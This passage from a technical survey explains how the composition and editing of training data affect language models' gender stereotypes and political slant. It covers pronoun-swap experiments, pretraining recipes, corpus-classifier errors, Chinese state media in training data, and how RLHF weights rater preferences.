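The first large test of such edits in pretraining used Pythia, a family of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers trained them on text in a fixed, public order and saved 154 checkpoints per model. Researchers can therefore return to a late checkpoint, edit the remaining text and rerun the rest of training.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) retrained four models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of training. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also replaced them in the last 21%.

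They adapted WinoBias to ask the model which of two pronouns could stand for an occupation, so a 50% share of stereotyped answers means no bias. The edit lowered that share at every model size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. The gender score on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. The edits did little harm to the models' results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

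This edit changed "he" to "she" and never the reverse, so it did not balance the pronouns. It made sentences about nurses more stereotyped and sentences about mechanics less so. A model that had learned to always answer "her" would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of male and female stereotypes. That could explain a fall toward 50%, but not the 6.9-billion-parameter model's fall below it. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns, which would also make the edit more effective.

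Surprisingly, the change worked even this late in training. The models were on their second pass through the data, so they had already trained on the same documents with the original pronouns. The step size had also fallen to near its minimum, a tenth of its peak.

### Editing the documents that match a test

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, turned this kind of experiment into a general procedure:

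1. Choose a checkpoint and find the test items on which the model shows the behaviour in question.
2. Search the text that the model read just before that checkpoint for documents that match those items.
3. Edit or replace the matching documents and leave the rest as they were, in the same order.
4. Return to the previous checkpoint, retrain on the altered text, and compare the result with a model retrained on the original text.

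They applied it to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in the pronoun's gender. They selected the pairs where the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then changed all the pronouns of the stereotyped gender to the other gender in every document that mentioned a profession from those pairs.

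| Model | Stereotype targeted | Test pairs | Documents edited | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Male professions | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | Female professions | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | Male professions | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | Female professions | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The edits narrowed the accuracy gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in all four cases. The smaller model had the larger gap and improved more. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each condition three times because repeating a run on identical data gave slightly different results, which they attribute to how training is spread over many processors. The larger model's results are still fragile because, with 18 pairs, one changed answer moves accuracy by more than 5 points.

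The matching was crude, since a document counted if it mentioned the profession anywhere, even if its pronouns referred to someone else. A parallel experiment on facts shows how much such matching can miss. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that the model had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and replaced the preceding documents that contained both names. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above what always guessing the most common answer would achieve. The learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that contained either name, which was 17–44% of the documents.

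Co-occurrence in recent text is therefore one of the causes of what a model learns. Earlier text and documents that link the two names indirectly may also contribute. Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that current methods for finding the relevant documents do not fully explain a model's biases.

The pronoun edits also covered very little of the training. For the smaller model, they spanned 500 steps, about 1 billion tokens of a 4-trillion-token pretraining run. The experiment ended after those steps, so it does not show whether the improvement would last if training continued on unedited text.

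### When stereotypes appear and how long they last

Yahia and colleagues tracked stereotypes throughout training, using checkpoints of three OLMo 2 models and one Pythia model. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, stereotyping rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining. The model's CrowS-Pairs score had already risen from 46% to 58% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of pretraining.

Later stages barely changed the overall score, which was 59.8% at the end of mid-training, 59.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 59.7% in the finished model. Some categories changed more. Between the end of mid-training and the finished model, the score for gender rose from 62% to 66%, while race fell from 60% to 56% and sexual orientation from 48% to 41%. The drop for sexual orientation was the largest of these changes, but it amounts to only seven of the 93 sentence pairs in that category.

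Because these scores don't measure how strong a preference is, Yahia and colleagues also measured the average difference in log probability between the two sentences of each StereoSet pair. They compared base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 on gender, race and profession. In six of the nine comparisons, the change was within the margin of error. In the other three, the difference increased by 8% for gender and 14% for profession in OLMo 2, and by 10% for profession in Qwen2.5.

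The researchers then used a method called activation patching to test whether post-training changes how the model represents a stereotype internally. In the sentence about Italy being full of "lazy" or "diligent" people, adding noise to the model's internal representation of "Italy" weakens its preference between the two words. The experimenter then restores the original signals at one point in the network and measures how much of the preference returns. Signals copied from the base model worked about as well in the post-trained model as its own signals did, and vice versa, which suggests that post-training leaves the learned association largely in place.

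Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence supports this for a model's preferences between ready-made sentences. The conclusion may not hold for text a model writes on request, since post-training tripled the odds of a female character in OLMo 3's stories about workers.

### Twenty-five pretraining recipes

The most direct evidence on data weights comes from DataDecide, a set of models that differ only in their pretraining data. Yahia and colleagues tested 25 of them, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Their data recipes vary the source corpus, leave out particular sources, apply stricter filters, or mix Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, in different proportions.

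| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97 | 56.17 |
| 25% | 61.82 | 57.66 |
| 50% | 61.40 | 58.56 |
| 75% | 63.49 | 58.62 |
| 100% | 61.92 | 59.15 |

As the share of DCLM-Baseline grows, the StereoSet score goes up and down, while the CrowS-Pairs score rises at every step, by 3 points in total.

To judge such differences, one needs to know how much scores vary by chance. Among ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. The difference between two such models varies more than either score, by a factor of √2, so its standard deviation is about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.2 on StereoSet. A single comparison should therefore exceed about 3.4 or 2.4 points, twice those values, before anyone relies on it. (These are rough thresholds, because the ten models had only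 410 million parameters and a different training corpus.)

The overall rise on CrowS-Pairs falls just short of its threshold, though the steady trend makes it more believable. On StereoSet, only the gap between the 0% and 75% mixtures exceeds the threshold, and it is the largest of ten comparisons. The standard deviation across all 25 recipes was 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 on StereoSet. If the larger models' scores vary as much with the seed as the smaller models' scores do, chance accounts for about half of the variance on each test.

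Quality filters had different effects on different corpora. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a classifier scored highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for the Falcon+CC corpus but lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM-Baseline. The increase is probably real, since keeping 20% of Falcon+CC also raised the score, by 2.39 points. The decrease may be chance, because keeping 20% of DCLM-Baseline raised the score by 0.30 points. On StereoSet, the 10% filter raised the score by 2.00 points for Falcon+CC and 1.00 point for DCLM-Baseline.

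Removing Reddit from Dolma brought the gender score closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. A developer who removed Reddit to reduce racial stereotypes could therefore report success or failure depending on the test. The overall scores changed by 0.1 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.6 on StereoSet, well within the variation between seeds.

Yahia and colleagues also note that each of the four recipes that left out part of Dolma had a higher CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance than the full corpus. This is weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be, because all four use the same full-corpus model. If that model scored low by chance, all four recipes would appear to raise the score. The category has only 72 sentence pairs, and its score varied by 19 points between seeds.

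Filtering for educational pages clearly did lower the CrowS-Pairs score. When DataDecide kept only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated most educational, the score fell from 59.15% to 52.00%, a drop of about four times the standard deviation expected from chance. Keeping 10% lowered it to 55.40%. StereoSet scores fell by less than 2 points in both cases. Educational pages may contain fewer of the complaints and generalizations that CrowS-Pairs tests for. But this filter could make models work less equally well for different users, since African-American English was about thirty times rarer in FineWeb-Edu than in the corpus FineWeb-Edu was filtered from.

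### Does the weighted-average formula explain these results?

The formula explains fairly well why most recipes changed so little. Under it, a mixture can only average its sources' predictions, and the model trained only on Dolma differs from the one trained only on DCLM-Baseline by just 1 point on StereoSet and 3 on CrowS-Pairs. A straight line between those two models' scores matches the mixtures' scores to within 1.8 points on StereoSet and 0.9 on CrowS-Pairs, and chance variation between seeds could produce errors of that size.

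The 75% mixture's StereoSet score is higher than that of either corpus alone. This is also consistent with the formula, because the formula averages probabilities and the score counts the sentence pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable. Suppose the Dolma model gives the stereotyped sentence a much higher probability than the alternative in one pair and a slightly lower one in another, and the DCLM model does the reverse. The mixture can then give the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in both pairs, and so score higher than either source.

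The formula also explains how a small edit can do more than a large change of sources. Nadkarni and colleagues changed less than 1% of the tokens, but these included all the pronouns of the stereotyped gender in the documents that mentioned the chosen professions. Replacing Dolma with DCLM-Baseline changes all the text, yet it may barely change the proportions of "he" and "she" near each profession, which determine the prediction. The educational filter fits this account if it sorts documents by a feature closely related to stereotyping, which would make it more like sorting the nurse texts by pronoun than by source.

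The formula does not explain the Pythia result. Suppose "he" follows 90% of openings about mechanics. If all parts of the training run counted equally, changing every "he" to "she" in the last 7% would lower the probability of "he" only to 84%, and editing the last 21% would lower it only to 71%. The model would still prefer "he" in both cases. Yet the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model reversed its preference after the 7% edit. Text late in the run must have counted for more than its share, and the formula does not account for where text is placed.

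After models acquire stereotypes early in training, their stereotype scores may stay level because the later text keeps repeating the same associations, rather than because the models can no longer change. The fact that models learn stereotypes early is therefore not a reason to edit only the early text.

No experiment has yet compared editing the training text with reweighting its sources on the same model and the same test. The edits completely reversed pronouns, a stronger change than any ordinary reweighting, and Nadkarni and colleagues measured the effect on test items they had selected for bias. A fairer comparison would train one model on reweighted sources and another on edited text, then test both on the same full set of questions.

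### Small models and disputed tests

All of these models are small by current standards. The recipe experiments used 1-billion-parameter models, the largest edited model had 7 billion parameters, and the largest model that Yahia and colleagues followed through training had 13 billion. The trend in Pythia suggests that the effect of edits grows with model size. There is no comparable evidence for recipes, so a larger model might be either more or less sensitive to its data mixture.

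A more serious problem is that the tests may be unreliable. Biderman and colleagues note that earlier researchers had questioned the validity of the original CrowS-Pairs. Biderman and colleagues used a revised English version, as did Yahia and colleagues, but still could not tell whether the fluctuations they saw during training were real changes in bias or a sign that the test is unreliable.

A score of 50% is also a poor standard for having no bias in some categories of CrowS-Pairs. Before any training, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the items on religion and 27% of those on sexual orientation. These scores must come from features such as the length or spelling of the sentences, because the model had not yet learned from any text. By the end of mid-training, the religion score had more than doubled to 43%. This suggests that the model had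 learned some religious stereotypes, even though a score of 43% would usually be read as a slight lean against them.

BBQ avoids comparing sentence probabilities, but its scores can mislead when a model favors particular answer letters. BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers about evenly over the letters, so a model that always picked "B" would appear to have almost no bias. The two smaller OLMo 2 models tended to choose particular letters whatever the question, both before and after post-training.

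### Edited data in fine-tuning

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining, but fine-tuning an existing model on edited text is cheaper. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues built a pipeline that uses language models to prepare such data. It creates word lists for each group, counts how often each group appears, removes strongly stereotyped sentences, and makes counterfactual edits to even out the counts.

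With two groups, their measure of imbalance is how far each group's share is from one half. In the original data it was 0.216 for gender, meaning that about 72% of the gendered words were male. Simple word swaps reduced the male share to 62%. A more careful version, which checks grammar and context before accepting an edit, reduced it to 58% while changing fewer than half as many sentences.

The careful version also made fewer mistakes. A human reviewer checked 100 decisions for each method and attribute, and counted leaving a sentence unchanged as correct when no good edit was possible.

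| Attribute | Correct, simple swaps | Correct, careful edits | Imbalance removed, simple swaps | Imbalance removed, careful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 44% | 63% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 85% | 6% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 47% | 7% |

Gender is the easiest attribute to edit because a sentence can contain "she" without being about gender. For example, "she reviewed the code" still makes sense if "she" becomes "he". Writers seldom mention age or religion unless it matters to the sentence, so swapping one age or religion for another often makes the sentence false or absurd. Most editing experiments concern gender, so their success may be hard to repeat for other groups.

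Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the data edited for gender, and compared them with the original models and with copies fine-tuned on a similar amount of unedited text. Many earlier studies lacked the second comparison, so the effects they reported could have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the edits. The models fine-tuned on edited data did not consistently score better on bias benchmarks.

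One possible reason is that the pipeline measures how often each gender appears but not which words appear with it. A dataset can mention men and women equally often and still call every nurse "she" and every mechanic "he". The amount of training may also matter. Görge and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, on a dataset with roughly 500,000 gendered sentences. The shorter Pythia edit updated the whole model over 21 billion tokens.

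## Political slant in the training text (2023–2026)

Researchers can change the gender in most sentences by swapping "he" for "she", but they can't turn a left-wing article into a right-wing one by swapping words. To study political slant, they have instead trained models further on partisan text, or counted the partisan text in an existing corpus and compared it with the model's answers. Only the first method is an experiment. The second covers far more data, but it can only show that a corpus and a model lean the same way.

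### Extra training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size: left, centre and right collections of news articles and of Reddit posts. They first removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, so any slant the models picked up came from ordinary political writing.

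The researchers measured slant with the political compass test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with and gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). RoBERTa fills in blanks, so they had it complete "I [blank] with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The clearest case was RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61.

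During this extra training, the partisan corpus had a sampling weight of 1, far more than any one political source gets in ordinary pretraining. But the corpus was small, with only about 35 million tokens of left-leaning Reddit posts. Feng and colleagues also tried more text and more epochs, but neither moved RoBERTa close to the ends of the scale.

The slant carried over to later tasks. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people and 86.2 on that against white people, while the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0 and 86.9. In detecting misinformation, left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and right-leaning models did the reverse. Combining the partisan models raised balanced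 accuracy on misinformation to 90.9%, from an average of 87.2% for single models. Feng and colleagues credit the mix of perspectives, but combining models usually improves accuracy whatever their politics, and they did not test combining models that all leaned the same way.

The political compass is a crude measure. Feng and colleagues mention criticisms that its statements are vague, focused on Western debates and biased toward libertarian answers. Changing the wording of political questions can also change a model's answers. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues replaced contested terms while keeping the substance the same, which reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. The general direction of the slant seems more reliable. *Uncovering Political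 Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' positions with votes in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and found a consistent centre-left lean that persisted when the prompts were paraphrased.

### Counting left and right in a corpus

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for this lean in the training data itself. Their 2026 revision used newer corpora and a different classifier, and some results changed considerably.

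They drew uniform random samples, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. In the revised version, the sample from Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of OLMo 3, has about 474,000 documents. A language model then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covers both political text with no clear lean and non-political text. The first version used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters for this, and the revised one uses Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, with Gemma breaking ties.

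| Data | Version of the study | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (OLMo 2 pretraining) | First | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 | First | 1.5% | 0.12% | 12.5 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3 pretraining) | Revised | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3 mid-training) | Revised | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2 pretraining) | Revised | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
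| The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | Revised | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 | Revised | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference data for OLMo 3 | Revised | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Every dataset has more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the imbalance is largest in the post-training data, which also has the least political text. (Whether post-training creates a model's slant or mostly preserves it is a separate question.)

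### How classifier errors could inflate the imbalance

To check the first classifier, Ceron and colleagues ran it on 4,434 news articles that people had already labelled. It misclassified 14.1% of the neutral articles as left and 5.5% as right. This ratio of 2.6 is close to the ratio of 2.8 in Dolma, so the Dolma ratio may partly reflect the classifier's errors.

Ceron and colleagues did not calculate how such errors could affect the totals, but a simple example shows it. Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents has 1,000 that lean left, 1,000 that lean right and 20,000 that resemble neutral news. The other 78,000 are documents such as recipes and product pages, which the classifier always labels correctly. It recognizes 66% of the partisan documents on each side, as it did with the news articles, and never mislabels one side as the other.

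| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan documents in the corpus | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Partisan documents labelled correctly | 660 | 660 |
| Neutral documents given this label by mistake | 2,820 | 1,100 |
| Total with this label | 3,480 | 1,760 |

The corpus is perfectly balanced, but the classifier finds twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones.

This doesn't mean that Dolma is balanced. The classifier must have made fewer errors on Dolma as a whole than on news, because it labeled only 4.2% of all documents left-leaning, correctly or not. If 20% of Dolma resembled neutral news, errors would account for 2.8 of the 4.2 points on the left and 1.1 of the 1.5 points on the right. The remaining 1.4 and 0.4 points would be even more lopsided, at about 3.5 to 1. But if the classifier labeled only 3% of these news-like documents right-leaning instead of 5.5%, the remainder would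 be 1.4 and 0.9 points, or about 1.5 to 1. A small change in the error rate can therefore more than halve the estimated imbalance, and Ceron and colleagues measured those rates on news articles, not on general web text.

The revised classifier's errors are more evenly split between left and right. It misclassifies 14% of neutral news articles, down from 20%. Its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly labelled about 140 of 2,923 test articles as left and 120 as right. This improvement may partly explain the lower ratio for Dolma 3, though Dolma 3 is also a different corpus. Errors that are nearly even are unlikely to produce a ratio of 6 to 1, so the evidence for a lean in the fine-tuning data seems stronger, unless the classifier behaves very differently on chatbot conversations. The new classifier also detects only 59% of left-leaning articles, compared with 75% of right-leaning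 ones, which would make a corpus look less left-leaning than it is.

In the first version of their paper, Ceron and colleagues also checked the result without a classifier, by counting documents from left- and right-leaning news outlets. Their Dolma sample had 2,624 documents from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Most of the outlets on their list lean left, and after they corrected for this, the split was about 59 to 41, or 1.5 to 1. The corrected ratio is better for judging whether the corpus favours left-leaning outlets over comparable right-leaning ones, but the uncorrected ratio is closer to the mix of text the model is trained on. Neither ratio measures the slant of individual articles, many of which are neutral.

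### Equal counts and equal influence

A developer who accepted the first version's figures could equalize left- and right-leaning text in Dolma by giving right-leaning documents a weight of 4.2/1.5, or about 2.8, or by giving left-leaning documents a weight of about 0.36. With the revised figures for Dolma 3, the weights would be about 1.8 and 0.56. Any of these weights would change the amount of text by less than 3% of the corpus.

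Even if the two sides had equal numbers of documents, the side with longer documents would have more influence over the model's answers, because a model trains on tokens. Some of the extra weight would also go to the wrong text, because 28% of the news articles that the first classifier labeled right-leaning were not.

A group of documents also has more influence on the topics it covers more often. Suppose a corpus is weighted to have equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, but 10% of the left-leaning documents discuss the minimum wage and only 2% of the right-leaning ones do. If 90% of the left-leaning passages on the minimum wage and 20% of the right-leaning ones favour raising it, a well-fitted model would favour raising it with a probability of (5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2)/6, or 78%. If the two groups had equal influence, the probability would be 55%.

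The political balance of real corpora varies by issue. In the Dolma sample from the first version of their paper, Ceron and colleagues found that 32% of the documents they scored supported a larger welfare state and 4% opposed it, while 11% favoured law-and-order policies and 16% opposed them. A single weight for right-leaning documents therefore cannot balance both issues.

Sources can also treat the same topics differently. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 52,304 articles from Wikipedia or on the matching articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by xAI's chatbot Grok. They then had each model debate simulated users over five turns and recorded how often it accepted their arguments. Before this training, the models accepted arguments from left-leaning users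 more often than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. In Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, training on Wikipedia preserved this pattern and training on Grokipedia reversed it. Both corpora had the same number of articles on the same subjects, so the difference came from how the articles were written, perhaps including their length, and a count of articles by topic would not have revealed it.

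Developers could remove partisan text instead of balancing it, as Ceron and colleagues suggested in the first version. A filter based on their first classifier would miss about a third of partisan news articles and delete a fifth of neutral ones. It would also remove some of the text in which people argue for their positions, which the model needs to explain those positions well.

### Do models take the same sides as their training data?

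Ceron and colleagues next compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. They used 239 statements from voting advice applications, which help voters in seven European countries find a party that matches their views. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for a larger welfare state. They asked the models about each statement in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers each time, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

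For the training data, a language model judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the score is

(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 to 1. For the welfare state in Dolma, it is (32 − 4)/(32 + 4), or 0.78. In the first version, the average correlation between the scores of the data and those of the models was 0.87. The revised version reports 0.88.

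These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight issues, so a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.98. For Pythia and its training corpus, the Pile, the correlation was 0.63, which was not statistically significant.

The correlation is also weak evidence of which corpus shaped a model. The pretraining corpora's scores correlated with one another at 0.97 to 0.99, so a model would match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. All of these corpora draw heavily on the same web, and the models could resemble them for that reason alone. If so, choosing a different web corpus would do little to change a model's political slant, much as switching from Dolma to DCLM-Baseline did little to change its stereotypes.

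The main difference between the data and the models was on foreign policy. In the first version, base models favoured an open foreign policy, but the pretraining documents did not. Ceron and colleagues found that the voting statements on this issue were mostly about the European Union, while the documents were about subjects such as the Middle East, Russia and American trade. The documents counted therefore covered the wrong contexts for predicting the models' answers.

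Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, made a similar comparison using 32 United States Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An earlier survey had asked 1,500 to 2,158 Americans about each case. For example, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the court that states could not ban large religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to eight models, 30 times each, and used keywords to find relevant documents in five training corpora. They then used Llama 3 70B to score how strongly each document supported the court's decision. On a sample of 80 documents, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human readers' scores.

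Two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their pretraining corpus. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with the American public's answers, or with those of Democrats or Republicans alone. This is unsurprising, since people who write about court cases online are not a random sample of the public.

The OLMo correlations are moderate and account for only 32–40% of the variation between cases. The other models add little evidence about cause, because Xu and colleagues did not have those models' exact training data. GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also matched Dolma better than it matched any of the human groups.

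Both studies used language models to judge the documents, which is another possible explanation for the match between the data and the models' slant. If the judging model labels ambiguous documents as supporting the side that language models tend to favour, the data will appear to share that slant even if it played no part in causing it. Human checks limit this risk, but they covered only 80 documents in the court study and 200 in the work by Ceron and colleagues.

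### State media in Chinese training data

Governments that control the press have an unusual influence over training data because they affect what gets written. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of this influence. One is an experiment on training data, and the others trace the same text through public corpora and commercial models.

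The researchers began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text that includes 189.5 million Chinese documents. They compared each document with news articles scripted by the Chinese state and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. To do this, they split every document into overlapping five-word sequences and scored the similarity of the sets from 0 to 1. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's website, gives the threshold for a match as 0.2. Two articles with 100 distinct sequences each would reach it by sharing 20, so a match can be a partial copy or a long quotation.

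About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, roughly 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, peaking at 24% for those that mention the party's plenums (meetings of its central committee).

Under the weighted-average formula, this second figure is the one that matters for political questions. State-coordinated text has about 15 times as much influence on the response to a prompt about a party plenum as its share of the corpus would suggest. A developer who discarded all the matching documents would lose less than 2% of the Chinese text but nearly a quarter of the documents about plenums.

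### What the extra training changed

Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. They asked it about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics before and after the extra training, and compared each pair of answers. If the training had made no difference, the later answer would be more favourable to the government about half the time. After the model had trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its later answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable in almost 80% of comparisons.

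Two other sets of documents served as controls: unscripted text from state-controlled media and general Chinese web text from CulturaX. Both also made the answers more favourable, but general web text had the smallest effect and scripted news the largest. Part of the increase from 50% to 80% therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind, so the difference between the three sets is better evidence of the scripts' influence than the total increase. The comparison probably understates that influence somewhat, because CulturaX also contains state-coordinated text.

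Like the stereotype score, the 80% counts comparisons and does not measure how much more favourable the answers were. Some changes were large. Llama 2 had called China an autocracy, but after the training it called it a democracy. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar scripts, such as Japanese.

This shows that state-coordinated text can cause a model to favour the government, but not how much it did so in any commercial model. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for Good Authority, the researchers urge caution because recently added documents influence models more strongly. The Pythia experiment also suggests this, since changing pronouns in the last 7% of training reversed a model's preference. In ordinary pretraining, state-coordinated documents are scattered among everything else, so 6,400 of them would probably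 have a much smaller effect.

### From the experiment to commercial models

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on state-coordinated media, since developers might have removed it from the training data. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of distinctive phrases from this media and asked them to continue. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text. The models were therefore very likely trained on this material or on copies of it, though memorization doesn't show that the material affected the opinions they express.

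The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Human raters who did not know which answer was which found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons. On questions that were not about China, their choices were close to chance. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that GPT-3.5 is more positive about everything in Chinese. Differences in post-training could still explain the result, since a developer may have trained a model more carefully on political questions in English.

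The last study covered 37 countries where most speakers of the main language live in the country, so the government has a lot of influence over text in that language. Models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but there was little difference in countries with a free press. Waight and colleagues say this is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages and what people dare to write online. Self-censorship would fit the researchers' broader argument about media control, but a developer could not correct it by removing state articles, because the criticism was never written.

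By the time *Nature* published the paper in May 2026, the commercial models in it were largely out of use, so the researchers repeated the tests on newer ones. Testing GPT-5.5 across 38 countries, they again found that answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power where the media were less open. They also found higher rates of memorized phrases, but these are hard to compare with the original rates. According to *Memorization Evidence*, also on the study's website, the researchers now count a match anywhere in the reply instead of only at the start, tell the newer models to continue the text without comment, and allow them longer replies.

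Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments produced any of this text to influence language models. They expect governments to start doing so, if they haven't already, because so many people now get political information from these models.

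## Weights in fine-tuning and in human preference data (2022–2026)

Models learn from state-scripted news and unbalanced web text in pretraining, but developers can still change their answers in post-training with far less data. Supervised fine-tuning uses its own mixture of example requests and answers. Preference training adds the judgements of raters, who may come mostly from one group or judge mostly one kind of topic. It also penalises the model for moving away from its earlier version, which in effect gives a weight to everything the model learned before.

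As in pretraining, a class of data most strongly affects the model's answers to prompts that resemble it. If 10,000 of 2 million example answers concern contested political questions, they make up only 0.5% of the mixture but largely determine how the fine-tuned model answers such questions.

### From raters' choices to a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater will choose:

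P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The loss on each pair is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the answer the rater chose and r_l is the score of the other. This is the logistic loss again, with a difference in scores in place of the distance from a boundary.

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. If a single reward model scores A higher than B by d, the average loss is −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d). The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, or d ≈ 0.85, so with enough judgements the model records the 70–30 split correctly.

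If each pair has only one judgement, however, the lead can keep growing, and the effect of loss weights could fade as it does in classifiers that fit every example. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO tends to drive the winning answer's probability to 1. Some of the paper's experiments use a variant whose loss has a finite target for the lead.

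### How 70% becomes 90% or more

The language model next trains to earn high scores. Its objective is to maximise

average r − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is its earlier version. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out, a 51–49 split among raters would then become 100–0.

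With the penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β). For two answers, this means

odds of A = earlier odds of A × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

The table applies this to the example, for three values of β that Xiao and colleagues also tested.

| A's share before preference training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 58% | over 99.9% |
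| 50% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | over 99.9% |

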